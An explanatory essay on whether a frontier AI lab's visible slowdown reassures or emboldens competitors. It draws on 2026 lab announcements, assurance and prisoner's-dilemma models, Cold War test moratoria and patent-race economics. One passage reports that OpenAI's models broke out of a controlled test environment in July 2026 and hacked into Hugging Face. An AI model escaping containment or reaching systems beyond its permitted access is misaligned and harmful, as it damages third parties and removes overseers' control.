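# Whether a visible AI slowdown reassures competitors or invites them to catch up

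## What is a visible slowdown, and why would competitors react to it?

A visible slowdown is a reduction in the pace of AI development that competitors learn about through an announcement, their own observation or an outside inspector. The developers concerned are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. At any given time, the company with the strongest models is the leader and the others are followers. The leader's lead is the time, usually some months, that a follower would need to match the leader's current capabilities.

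In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies at or near the front of AI development, each delayed part of their training for safety reasons and announced it publicly. Whether such a step makes the whole field more careful depends largely on how competitors respond. They might slow down too, use the time to catch up, or ignore it. Which response to expect depends partly on exactly what the leader has stopped, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how a model is made.

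### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, when it makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but still needs to be adapted for use.

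Post-training shapes the model, and one of its main techniques is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries things and receives a reward for good results, such as an answer that human raters prefer or a piece of mathematics that a computer can check. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They then build a product around it, with content filters, web access and other tools, release it, and continue to monitor and update it. Both pretraining and RL consist of training runs, which are continuous computations that each produce or improve a model.

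Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more computing power in pretraining. Since January 2025, according to the same survey, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. A developer that postpones only its next pretraining run can therefore keep improving the models it already has.

Release is also a less important milestone than it seems, because a company can use a finished model internally long before customers see it. Much of that internal work now consists of helping to build the next model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. Internal use is therefore a stage of development that a developer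 can slow. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

### Four acts that go by the name of a pause

Companies and journalists use the word "pause" loosely. When OpenAI announced its slowdown in August 2026, Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing its frontier training efforts, while Fortune (2026) reported a two-week pause in "some aspects" of training. OpenAI itself wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". All three described the same decisions, in which some RL stopped for two weeks, the largest planned RL run stayed on hold and smaller runs continued. A competitor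 that read only the headlines could have reached quite different estimates of how much time it had gained, depending on which ones it read.

"Slowdown" can refer to at least four separate acts. The most direct is to stop a training run, or to put off one that was ready to start. This directly delays the next model, but it is hard to see from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that satellite and infrared images could help to locate a hidden data centre. An inspector who has found the computing power must still show that nobody is using it for a large training run, a separate problem that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) addresses. A developer that stops training can use the same chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, and the building may look much as it did before.

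A developer can also promise not to start a larger training run than its last. The promise is public, but whether the developer keeps it is about as hard to observe as a stopped run. A company with no larger run scheduled also gives up nothing until it would otherwise have started one.

Delaying a release is the easiest of the four for a competitor to notice, provided it knows that the model exists, because a product is missing from the market. It is also the least connected to the pace of development, since the developer can go on using the model to build the next one. It may even slow followers more than the leader, because followers can't train their own models on the outputs of a stronger model that stays inside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this technique, called distillation, as a cheap way to spread advanced capabilities, even from models whose makers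 keep the weights private.

The last of the four is to move staff or computing power from making models more capable to making them safer. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff out of its RL, pretraining and inference teams over a few months and planned to move more than 100 others. Safety work can also take considerable computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses about a fifth as much as the model activity it watches. Outsiders learn of such transfers mainly from the company or from people who change employers. The transfers are also ambiguous, because Anthropic's safety work includes cleaning up its RL environments and pretraining data, and a sceptical competitor might suspect that cleaner training data will make a model more capable as well as safer.

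In 2026 the labs themselves use the word "pacing" for deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development, and it can cover all four acts. Amodei said it means taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm that this has happened, and explicitly ruled out the meaning of halting training or technical progress. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, similarly argued in remarks quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing has no fixed length and that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. This is sensible engineering but a rather vague message to competitors, because a follower cannot tell from it how long the leader will wait, or whether the leader would have needed the time anyway.

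### Alone, on condition, or by agreement

Slowdowns also differ in how they depend on what others do. In a unilateral pause, one developer stops regardless of what the others do. A conditional pause starts or continues only if named others also stop. In an agreed slowdown, the parties set the terms together, preferably with a way to check that everyone follows them.

Amodei's plan of September 2026 has one unilateral step and two that need agreement. First, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. This would let others verify a slowdown, though it does not slow anything down itself. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks they will need government support for this because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.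 Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones where possible.

A slowdown can begin unilaterally and later depend on what competitors do. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international deal. Lifland would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then only as fast as the competition required.

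Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood of August 2026 to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. Siegler conceded that the analogy was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow. That difference is important because the rule against overtaking lets drivers slow down without losing their positions, and no such rule protected a lab that eased off. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that a month later the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, but an endorsement does not stop a lab from overtaking the others.

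### Who is racing, and for what

In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were competing for the technical lead. Two other American companies, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, were also building frontier models. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu (GLM), ByteDance (Doubao) and Tencent (Hunyuan).

The companies are competing for different things. Siegler's list includes talent, the best models, the best test scores, recursive self-improvement, and artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In an ordinary market, the firm that comes second loses some sales. Coming second could be much worse if AI speeds up its own development, because a small lead might then grow by itself.

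Being first also serves Anthropic's theory of how to make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts responsible practices and so presses others to match them. He writes that this works better when the company is ahead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI's leaders consider AI from commercial, national and human perspectives. They propose limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but hold that it is imperative to keep building smarter systems.

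Google is partly protecting its search engine, since a better assistant from another company could draw people away from it. Meta wants strong models for its social networks and would rather not depend on a competitor for them. Leading the field would help xAI attract users and engineers who now go elsewhere. The Chinese developers could win customers at home and abroad. China also has a national stake in their success, and American officials feel strongly that the US has one in staying ahead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in early September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

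These differences affect how each competitor would interpret a slowdown. A company that mainly wants customers will watch the leader's release dates. One that hopes to automate its own research has more reason to care about the leader's training and internal use, which are much harder for it to observe.

### Three predictions

The hopeful prediction is that restraint by one competitor removes the fear that drives the others to race. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed that July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If this is true of their employers, each lab moves fast in good part because the others do, and a lab that sees a competitor slow down can do the same without losing ground to it. Slowing down because a competitor has slowed down is called reciprocal restraint.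 Some people inside the labs would certainly welcome it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Lifland applies the idea to countries as well, since one purpose of the proposed pause is to signal seriousness to China before negotiations start.

Amodei describes how recruiting, rather than fear, can lead companies to imitate each other. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he does not claim in the essay that recruits have ever persuaded a competitor to delay a training run, which would cost much more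 than most practices a candidate might admire.

The opposite prediction is that a slowdown gives competitors a chance to catch up. Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The same reasoning applies between American companies. In a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Besides continuing its own work, a follower could bring forward a training run or court the leader's customers while they wait for a better model. If AI is also speeding up AI research, the leader may struggle to make up the lost time.

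Followers may also distrust a call to slow down. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported critics' worry that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. A follower that shares this worry will see a call for restraint as an attempt to keep it behind, and will have one more reason to press on. But a leader that slows down alone doesn't hold followers back, so the complaint seems to have force only where the followers must slow down too.

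Both predictions assume that competitors set their pace by watching one another. A third possibility is that they mostly ignore the slowdown because money, chips and customers determine how fast they go. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies are also investing hundreds of billions in the infrastructure to train and run such systems. A lab that has paid for its chips and promised its customers a new model has strong reasons to train on schedule, even if a competitor's slowdown reassures it. Labs that want to use the slowdown to catch up cannot speed up if they are short of chips. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes a similar point about the whole industry in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), arguing that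 competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even after so many public calls for one.

More than one of these predictions can be right at once. A slowdown might reassure an American company while a Chinese one ignores it, or the other way round. The predictions are also hard to tell apart. If the leader stops and a follower carries on as before, the gap closes, but it would close just as fast if the leader had stopped in secret. A shrinking lead is therefore no evidence that the follower treated the slowdown as a chance to catch up. The follower would have to do something it would not have done without the news.

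Cases where one lab seems to slow down in response to another need the same care, because both may have slowed for the same reason. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. A lab that delayed its training on this advice would be reacting to the break-in, and would have had the same reason to delay even if OpenAI had never paused.

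## When does one side's restraint lead the other to hold back?

Whether a follower slows down when the leader does depends on whether it was racing out of fear or to win. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can express this difference in numbers. It can also show how sure a fearful follower must be that the leader will hold back before slowing down makes sense.

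### Fear and temptation

Suppose the leader has visibly stopped. A follower must decide whether to slow down too, without knowing whether the leader will stay stopped or start again. That gives four possible outcomes, each scored by how much the follower likes it. The scores are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

| Assurance game | Leader stays stopped | Leader races |
|---|---|---|
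| Follower slows | 4 | 0 |
| Follower races | 3 | 2 |

A follower with these scores is in an assurance game. It would most like both sides to hold back. Racing while the leader holds back would bring it customers and prestige, but it would have to build powerful systems in a hurry and accept the risks, so it scores that result at 3. If both race, it gets the risks without the advantage. Its worst outcome is to slow down while the leader carries on.

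Let p be the chance, in the follower's opinion, that the leader stays stopped. The average score from each choice is then:

- slowing: 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p
- racing: 3 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Slowing is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. Even a follower that wants a slower field will therefore race if it thinks the leader has only a 60 per cent chance of keeping its word. A follower needs more confidence when it stands to lose more by trusting wrongly. If slowing alone would be a disaster, scored at −4 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86 per cent. A company that expects self-improving AI might well score slowing alone that way.

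The leader also takes a risk by stopping first. Under the same scores, it gets 4 if the follower then slows and 0 if the follower keeps racing, compared with 2 if both race. Stopping first therefore makes sense only if the follower is at least 50% likely to slow down too.

Now raise a single number. Suppose that the follower would gain so much from racing alone that it scores this result at 5.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Leader stays stopped | Leader races |
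|---|---|---|
| Follower slows | 4 | 0 |
| Follower races | 5 | 2 |

Slowing still earns 4p on average, but racing now earns 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Slowing would be as good only if p were at least 2, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Even a follower that is certain the leader will stop will race, because racing then earns 5 and slowing earns 4. If both sides have these payoffs, both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both held back.

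As the score for racing alone rises, the follower needs more assurance that the leader will hold back. At a score of 3.5 it needs to be 80 per cent sure, and at 4 it needs to be certain. Above 4 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no assurance is enough. Announcements, outside inspectors and evidence of idle chips can all raise p, which may be enough in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma they only confirm to the follower that it has a chance to race alone. It will hold back only if the scores themselves change, for instance through a penalty for racing or a share in whatever the leader gains.

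Much of the public argument over slowing down is about which table applies. The US Treasury Secretary, who said the Chinese "won't pause", assumes either that Chinese developers are in the second table or that they will never trust an American stop enough to act as if they were in the first.

### Gestures that cost enough

In practice, neither the leader nor the follower knows which table describes the other. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied this problem among states. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) proposed that states can learn about each other through costly signals, acts that show a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking them. His central result is that two trustworthy sides can reassure each other if trustworthy sides are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are.

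*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents its model as a two-round game. Each side is either benign, with the preferences of an assurance game, or hostile, with those of a prisoner's dilemma. It knows its own type but not the other's. Its trust, t, is the probability it assigns to the other being benign. Both sides choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, see each other's choice, and then choose again. The stakes in the first round are α times those in the second, so when α is small, a side risks little by cooperating in the first round.

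In their version, a benign side scores 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. A hostile side scores 2 if it exploits the other and 1 if both cooperate, with the other scores unchanged. These scores are enough to work out which gestures are informative.

A hostile side that fakes goodwill in the opening round gives up α, whichever type it faces. In return, it has probability t of exploiting a trusting opponent in the final round, which is worth 2, so faking is worthwhile whenever α < 2t. A benign side that cooperates gains α + 2 if the other side is benign and loses α if it is hostile, so it will take the risk as long as t(α + 2) ≥ (1 − t)α. If t, the level of trust, is one third, a gesture is useful only when the opening stakes are between two thirds of the final stakes and twice the final stakes. Hostile sides would also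 make the gesture if the stakes were lower, and benign sides would not risk it if they were higher.

If trust falls to one in ten, the band runs only from 0.20 to 0.25, so a distrustful pair needs a smaller gesture and has to judge its size more exactly. But the band never disappears, so Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a way to reassure each other, however suspicious they are at the start. This contradicts offensive realism, which holds that states can never be confident of one another's intentions and must plan for the worst. Its adherents argue that any gesture safe enough for a nervous state to make gives up so little that a hostile one could copy it.

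Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played it as a game for money at Purdue University. A computer paired them at random, made each player benign or hostile, and told them only the odds that their partner was benign. As the model predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the final round when the opening stakes had been intermediate. Cooperation was also better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher: benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest.

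The effects were much weaker than predicted, though. In theory, benign pairs would always have ended up cooperating in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, but in the experiment they often failed to. Players also made fewer friendly moves when initial trust was low, although on Kydd's account low trust should not have prevented reassurance. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for company boards, but the set-up favoured the theory because the players, unlike competing AI labs, had clear rules, saw every move and knew the exact odds.

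For AI, the model implies that a slowdown reassures competitors only if a leader bent on winning would not have made it. Postponing a training run that was ready to start might qualify, but a promise that requires no sacrifice would not. However, a sacrifice by the leader provides information only about the leader. A hostile follower that interprets it correctly learns that it can exploit the leader.

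### Small steps, and what happens when they repeat

Some four decades earlier, Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought that the pattern of an arms race could also work in reverse. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a student newspaper report, summarises a talk in which he told a Harvard disarmament group that the great powers' systems were geared to respond to each other's moves, and that this offered some hope. Rivals who answered every threat with another might also answer a concession with one of their own.

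He published the full plan in 1962 under the name Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. Bunn (2023) summarizes it in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*. One side declares a new policy of reducing tension and takes a step large enough for the opponent to notice but too small to endanger its own security. It invites the opponent to take a step of its own choosing, because a suspicious opponent will probably consider any specific demand excessive. If the opponent responds, the next step can be larger. If the opponent does nothing, the first side keeps taking small steps until the change of policy is undeniable. If the opponent makes an aggressive move, the first side gives a measured reply that is firm enough to show that the policy is not weakness.

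This is in some tension with Kydd's model, since a hostile side could also take a step that endangers nothing. Osgood's answer is repetition. One small concession proves little, but a long run of them adds up to a real sacrifice, and a side that was only pretending would eventually lose patience. For a leading AI developer, the equivalent would be to announce a series of short delays instead of a single long one, and to lengthen them when another company reciprocated. It would lose time with each delay that went unanswered.

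Repetition can give even a follower that wants to win a reason to hold back. If the two sides play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, each might slow only for as long as the other has never raced. The follower then gets 4 in every round of mutual restraint. If it races, it gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, because the leader races too. Racing therefore gains it 1 now but loses it 2 in each later round. If the chance of another round is always at least one in three, the expected loss at least matches the gain, so the follower does at least as well by holding back. Visibility does matter in this repeated game, because the leader cannot punish a breach it has not noticed.

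This reasoning fails if one side can win permanently. The threat of racing in later rounds does not deter a side that expects to be out of reach by then. Suppose that racing gives the follower a chance w of a lead so large that it can ignore its rivals from then on, and that such a lead is worth 10 per round. Its expected payoff afterwards is 10w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 8w, per round. This exceeds the 4 from mutual restraint when w is above one in four, however long the contest lasts. Cooperation would then be easiest while everyone thinks the decisive stage is far off, and would weaken as that stage approached. The fear that AI research will soon automate itself is partly a belief that w is no longer small.

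### Kennedy and atmospheric tests, 1963

Several times during the Cold War, one side stopped something important and the other had to decide how to respond. Governments have since opened many of the records. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) examine three of these cases and caution that so few American and Soviet examples cannot establish general rules. The cases also differ from AI because each superpower had enough nuclear weapons to survive falling a few tests behind, so a final, decisive lead was less likely than one may seem to an AI company today.

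In March 1958, before John F. Kennedy's halt, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, which put President Eisenhower under political pressure to respond. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe how he waited for an international conference of scientists to report on whether monitoring stations could detect tests. The day after the conference finished, he offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries carried out some last tests and then stopped for nearly three years. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) counts the moratorium as a success that ended in failure. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resumed testing in September 1961, under pressure from his military and during a crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in that year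 and the next.

Kennedy made his own announcement on 10 June 1963, in a speech on peace at American University in Washington. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, he said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" and would not be "the first to resume". Bunn describes this as a unilateral stop to nuclear testing, but the pledge was conditional and did not cover underground tests. It also did not interrupt any atmospheric testing, because the last American atmospheric test had taken place the previous November. In AI terms, it was closer to promising not to start a new training run than to cancelling one in progress.

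The Soviet government could check the promise without anyone's permission. The scientists had concluded in 1958 that a network of stations would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, far below the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes. Kennedy's staff had consulted Soviet officials informally before the speech. Afterward, Bunn recounts, the Soviet authorities switched off the radio jammers so that citizens could hear it and printed the full text in their main newspapers.

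The response came within ten days, when the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted the idea of a treaty that covered tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, call this a surprise, since he had previously insisted on banning every kind of test or none. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. In the following months both sides announced cuts in military spending and in the production of bomb material that they had not negotiated in detail, and Khrushchev spoke of a "policy of reciprocal example".

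Supporters of Osgood's plan regard all this as its best success. Bunn adds that the Soviet Union paused its testing after the speech without announcing it. That evidence is weak, because the last Soviet atmospheric test had been in December 1962, more than five months before Kennedy spoke. Khrushchev's change of position on the treaty is stronger evidence. He told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt.

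Burr and Montford agree that the speech and secret messages between the leaders "broke the ice", but in their account conditions already favoured a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Each wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, with Washington thinking mainly of China and Moscow of West Germany. The partial treaty also avoided the quarrel over inspections that had blocked a complete ban for years. Some of the pressure came from inside the Soviet weapons programme, where Adamskii, a physicist at the Arzamas-16 laboratory, and his colleagues worried about the medical effects of fallout. He later described how they tried to persuade policymakers to accept a ban on everything but underground tests. *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, credits Andrei Sakharov with finally convincing the leadership.

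This case therefore gives only modest historical support for reassurance, since the speech helped two governments reach a bargain that both had come to want. The speech risked fairly little, which by Kydd's standard made it a weak signal, but it could still work because neither side had much to gain from more atmospheric tests as long as it could keep testing underground. American officials disagreed about which game they were playing. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the country would be in more danger without a treaty than with one. The military chiefs argued in April 1963 that only energetic testing in every environment could keep the United States superior. Kennedy won them over by promising an aggressive underground programme and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese write that the treaty did not impede the development of nuclear weapons but "merely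 drove it underground".

### The Soviet moratorium, 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev gave up more than Kennedy and got less in return. Shortly after taking power, he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, from 6 August 1985 until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined in. He renewed the halt several times, even though the United States kept testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported the August 1986 extension, when he challenged President Reagan to sign a full test ban at a summit later that year. The Soviet Union abstained for 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests, by Bidgood and Revill's count.

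The Americans refused partly because they doubted they could see whether the Soviets had really stopped testing. Jack Matlock, later Reagan's ambassador in Moscow, recalled that officials remembered Khrushchev's sudden return to testing in 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again". They distrusted any moratorium without verification. Gorbachev made matters worse by writing to Reagan privately only a day before he announced the halt publicly. Matlock considered this typical of Moscow when it expected no agreement. The administration was hardly more considerate. It hurried to get ahead of Gorbachev's announcement by publicising an invitation for Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada.

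The Soviet offer of inspections did not persuade the United States to stop nuclear testing, which suggests that distrust was not the main obstacle. On 5 December 1985, Gorbachev wrote that American inspectors would be welcome in the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating, provided that the United States stopped testing too. Time magazine reported that the administration "suddenly" began to listen. But later that month, as Bidgood and Revill show from the presidential directive, Reagan decided that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack, a reason that inspections could not address.

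Their study gives several reasons for this preference, and the most convincing is timing. The United States was in the middle of a modernisation programme begun in 1981, whereas Soviet modernisation had slowed. Some American officials believed that the Soviet Union had carried out an unusually large number of tests just before it stopped. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests; they don't have any more to do", and that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up. His officials also suspected that the Soviets were trying to hobble the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned missile shield. This suspicion had some basis, since a Soviet paper for the 1986 Reykjavik summit discussed how limits on testing could constrain American work on directed-energy weapons.

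In the terms of the tables, the United States scored higher for testing while the Soviet Union abstained than for mutual restraint. It kept to its existing programme during the moratorium, and nothing in Bidgood and Revill's account suggests that it tested more because the Soviet Union had stopped. The parallel for AI is a follower with a new cluster of chips and a half-finished model, which hears the leader call for a general pause just after completing a model of its own.

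The moratorium was also becoming harder to defend in Moscow. An American analysis in the Reagan Library noted that Gorbachev went on television to answer citizens who had written in alarm about the risk. In December 1986 senior ministers and officials, including the foreign minister and the heads of the army and the KGB, advised the party leadership to end the halt. Their secret memorandum, published in translation as the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), counted 23 American tests so far and warned that further abstention "might cause harm to our security". But it also called the moratorium politically valuable. To keep that benefit, it proposed that the Soviet Union wait for the first American test of 1987 and then test only about as often as it had before the halt. The United States conducted that test in February.

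The Soviet moratorium failed to bring about a matching American halt. Its effect on trust is harder to assess. Soviet and American experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing, in 1988 the two countries measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they ratified two older treaties that limited underground tests. Alan Collins, a scholar whom Bidgood and Revill quote, argued that Gorbachev's willingness to persist despite American resistance began to break down Western distrust. Kydd also applied his theory of costly signals to Gorbachev. But the moratorium was only one of many Soviet concessions in those years, and the later ones gave up more. *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), a reply to Collins, accepts that the strategy of gradual concessions helped to end the military conflict, but objects that the Cold War was about more than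 the military balance.

At the time, Gorbachev saw little sign that Soviet restraint was working. In an April 1986 conversation published by the National Security Archive, he complained to visiting members of Congress that the West dismissed his proposals as propaganda. He asked why, if it believed that, the West didn't test his intentions by accepting them.

Gorbachev had more success when he followed the United States. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its short-range ground-launched nuclear weapons and withdraw others from ships, whether or not Moscow did the same. Gorbachev answered with similar cuts about a week later. By then relations were warm, Bush had telephoned him in advance, and both countries had mostly finished modernising their arsenals. The Soviet Union was also running out of money, and its officials expected the cuts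 to save 11 billion roubles. Because it had such a strong financial reason to make cuts, its response is weak evidence that one side's example leads the other to hold back. The exchange does support Bidgood and Revill's suggestion that one-sided restraint is more likely to succeed once weapons development has levelled off, but AI development in 2026 has not levelled off.

### The renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

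On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether and demanded nothing from the Soviet Union in exchange. The United States would destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence, such as vaccines.

Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers did not value highly. His scientific advisory committee had reported that germ weapons were slow, unpredictable and unreliable in the field, and that they deteriorated in storage. The National Security Council judged their value for retaliation to be "not great", and the country already had a vast nuclear arsenal. Officials also worried that poorer countries might acquire such weapons cheaply, and the government faced criticism at home and abroad for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Historians usually give these reasons for the decision. They also make it a poor signal by Kydd's test, because an aggressive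 United States could have made the same choice for the same reasons.

The government tried to show that it meant what it said. From July 1971 it destroyed stocks and converted facilities to other uses. The press reported this widely, and Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers could follow every step. The Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted site. But no visitor could confirm that secret work had stopped everywhere else, and a laboratory that studies dangerous germs for defence has much of what it would need to study them for attack. Sergei Rogov, the director of a Russian institute for American studies, later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed the assurances whatever the United States did to prove them.

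Soviet diplomats nonetheless dropped their insistence on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. American negotiators noticed signs of this shift in August 1970, and by the following March the Soviet Union had submitted a draft that dealt with biological weapons separately. On 5 August 1971 the two governments presented identical texts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in 1972. Bidgood and Revill think that Nixon's decision helped to build momentum for the treaty. They also point to Soviet motives that had little to do with biological weapons. Moscow's relations with China were deteriorating, the arms race was expensive, and both superpowers seem to have used the talks as a step toward the nuclear negotiations they cared about more.

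The Soviet Union secretly kept its own biological weapons programme and greatly expanded it after signing the treaty, which had no system of inspections. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, acknowledged this in 1992. Nixon's restraint did not necessarily provoke the expansion, since Soviet planners may have wanted the weapons anyway or assumed that the Americans were cheating too. But the case shows how badly outsiders can misjudge a follower's response if they look only at what it says and signs. A leader that stops in the hope that the follower will do the same needs a way to check the follower's laboratories as well as opening its own.

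## When does a slowdown make competitors speed up?

A follower that is racing to win has most reason to spend heavily when the spending could change the result. Suppose that reaching some decisive capability first is worth 100 to it, and that a sprint (a few months of extra chips, staff and overtime) costs 10. If the follower is twelve months behind the leader, sprinting raises its chance of winning from 5 to 10 per cent. That gain is worth 5, which is less than the sprint costs. If it is three months behind, sprinting raises its chance from 20 to 40 per cent, a gain worth 20 for the same cost.

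If the leader paused for nine months and the follower carried on, the follower would move from the first position to the second and start to sprint, even though its opinion of the technology's dangers had not changed. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on extra effort shifting the odds more in a close race. If sprinting from three months behind raised the follower's chance of winning from 20 to only 28 per cent, it would have too little reason to do so.

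### Races for a patent

Economists worked out this logic in the 1980s for firms competing for a patent. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models a simple race between two firms. Each must complete two stages of research, and the first to finish both takes the whole prize. At every moment, each firm chooses its speed, meaning its chance per unit of time of completing its current stage. Each increase in speed costs more than the last because good ideas and talented researchers are scarce. A firm also pays a fixed cost for as long as it stays in the race. Each firm always knows which stage the other has reached.

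A firm in this model raises its speed until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Its effort therefore depends on how much better off the next breakthrough would make it. Take a prize of 100, with no interest and no fixed cost, and suppose that doubling the speed quadruples the spending. The model then has this solution, with speeds as percentages of the highest:

| Position | Value now | Value after next breakthrough | Gain | Speed |
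|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, one stage ahead | 62 | 100 | 38 | 57 |
| Follower, one stage behind | 8 | 33 | 25 | 38 |
| Either firm, level in the final stage | 33 | 100 | 67 | 100 |

A firm that is ahead already holds a position worth 62, so finishing would gain it only 38 and it can ease off. If the follower draws level, the leader's position drops to 33 and finishing would gain it 67. The follower's incentive grows too, because its next breakthrough would win the race instead of bringing it level. The former leader speeds up by about three quarters and the former follower by more than two and a half times. Grossman and Shapiro proved that, throughout their model, the leader works harder than an active follower and both work harder still once they are level. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found the same pattern, with effort rising as the gap shrinks, although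 in their second model it holds only under certain conditions.

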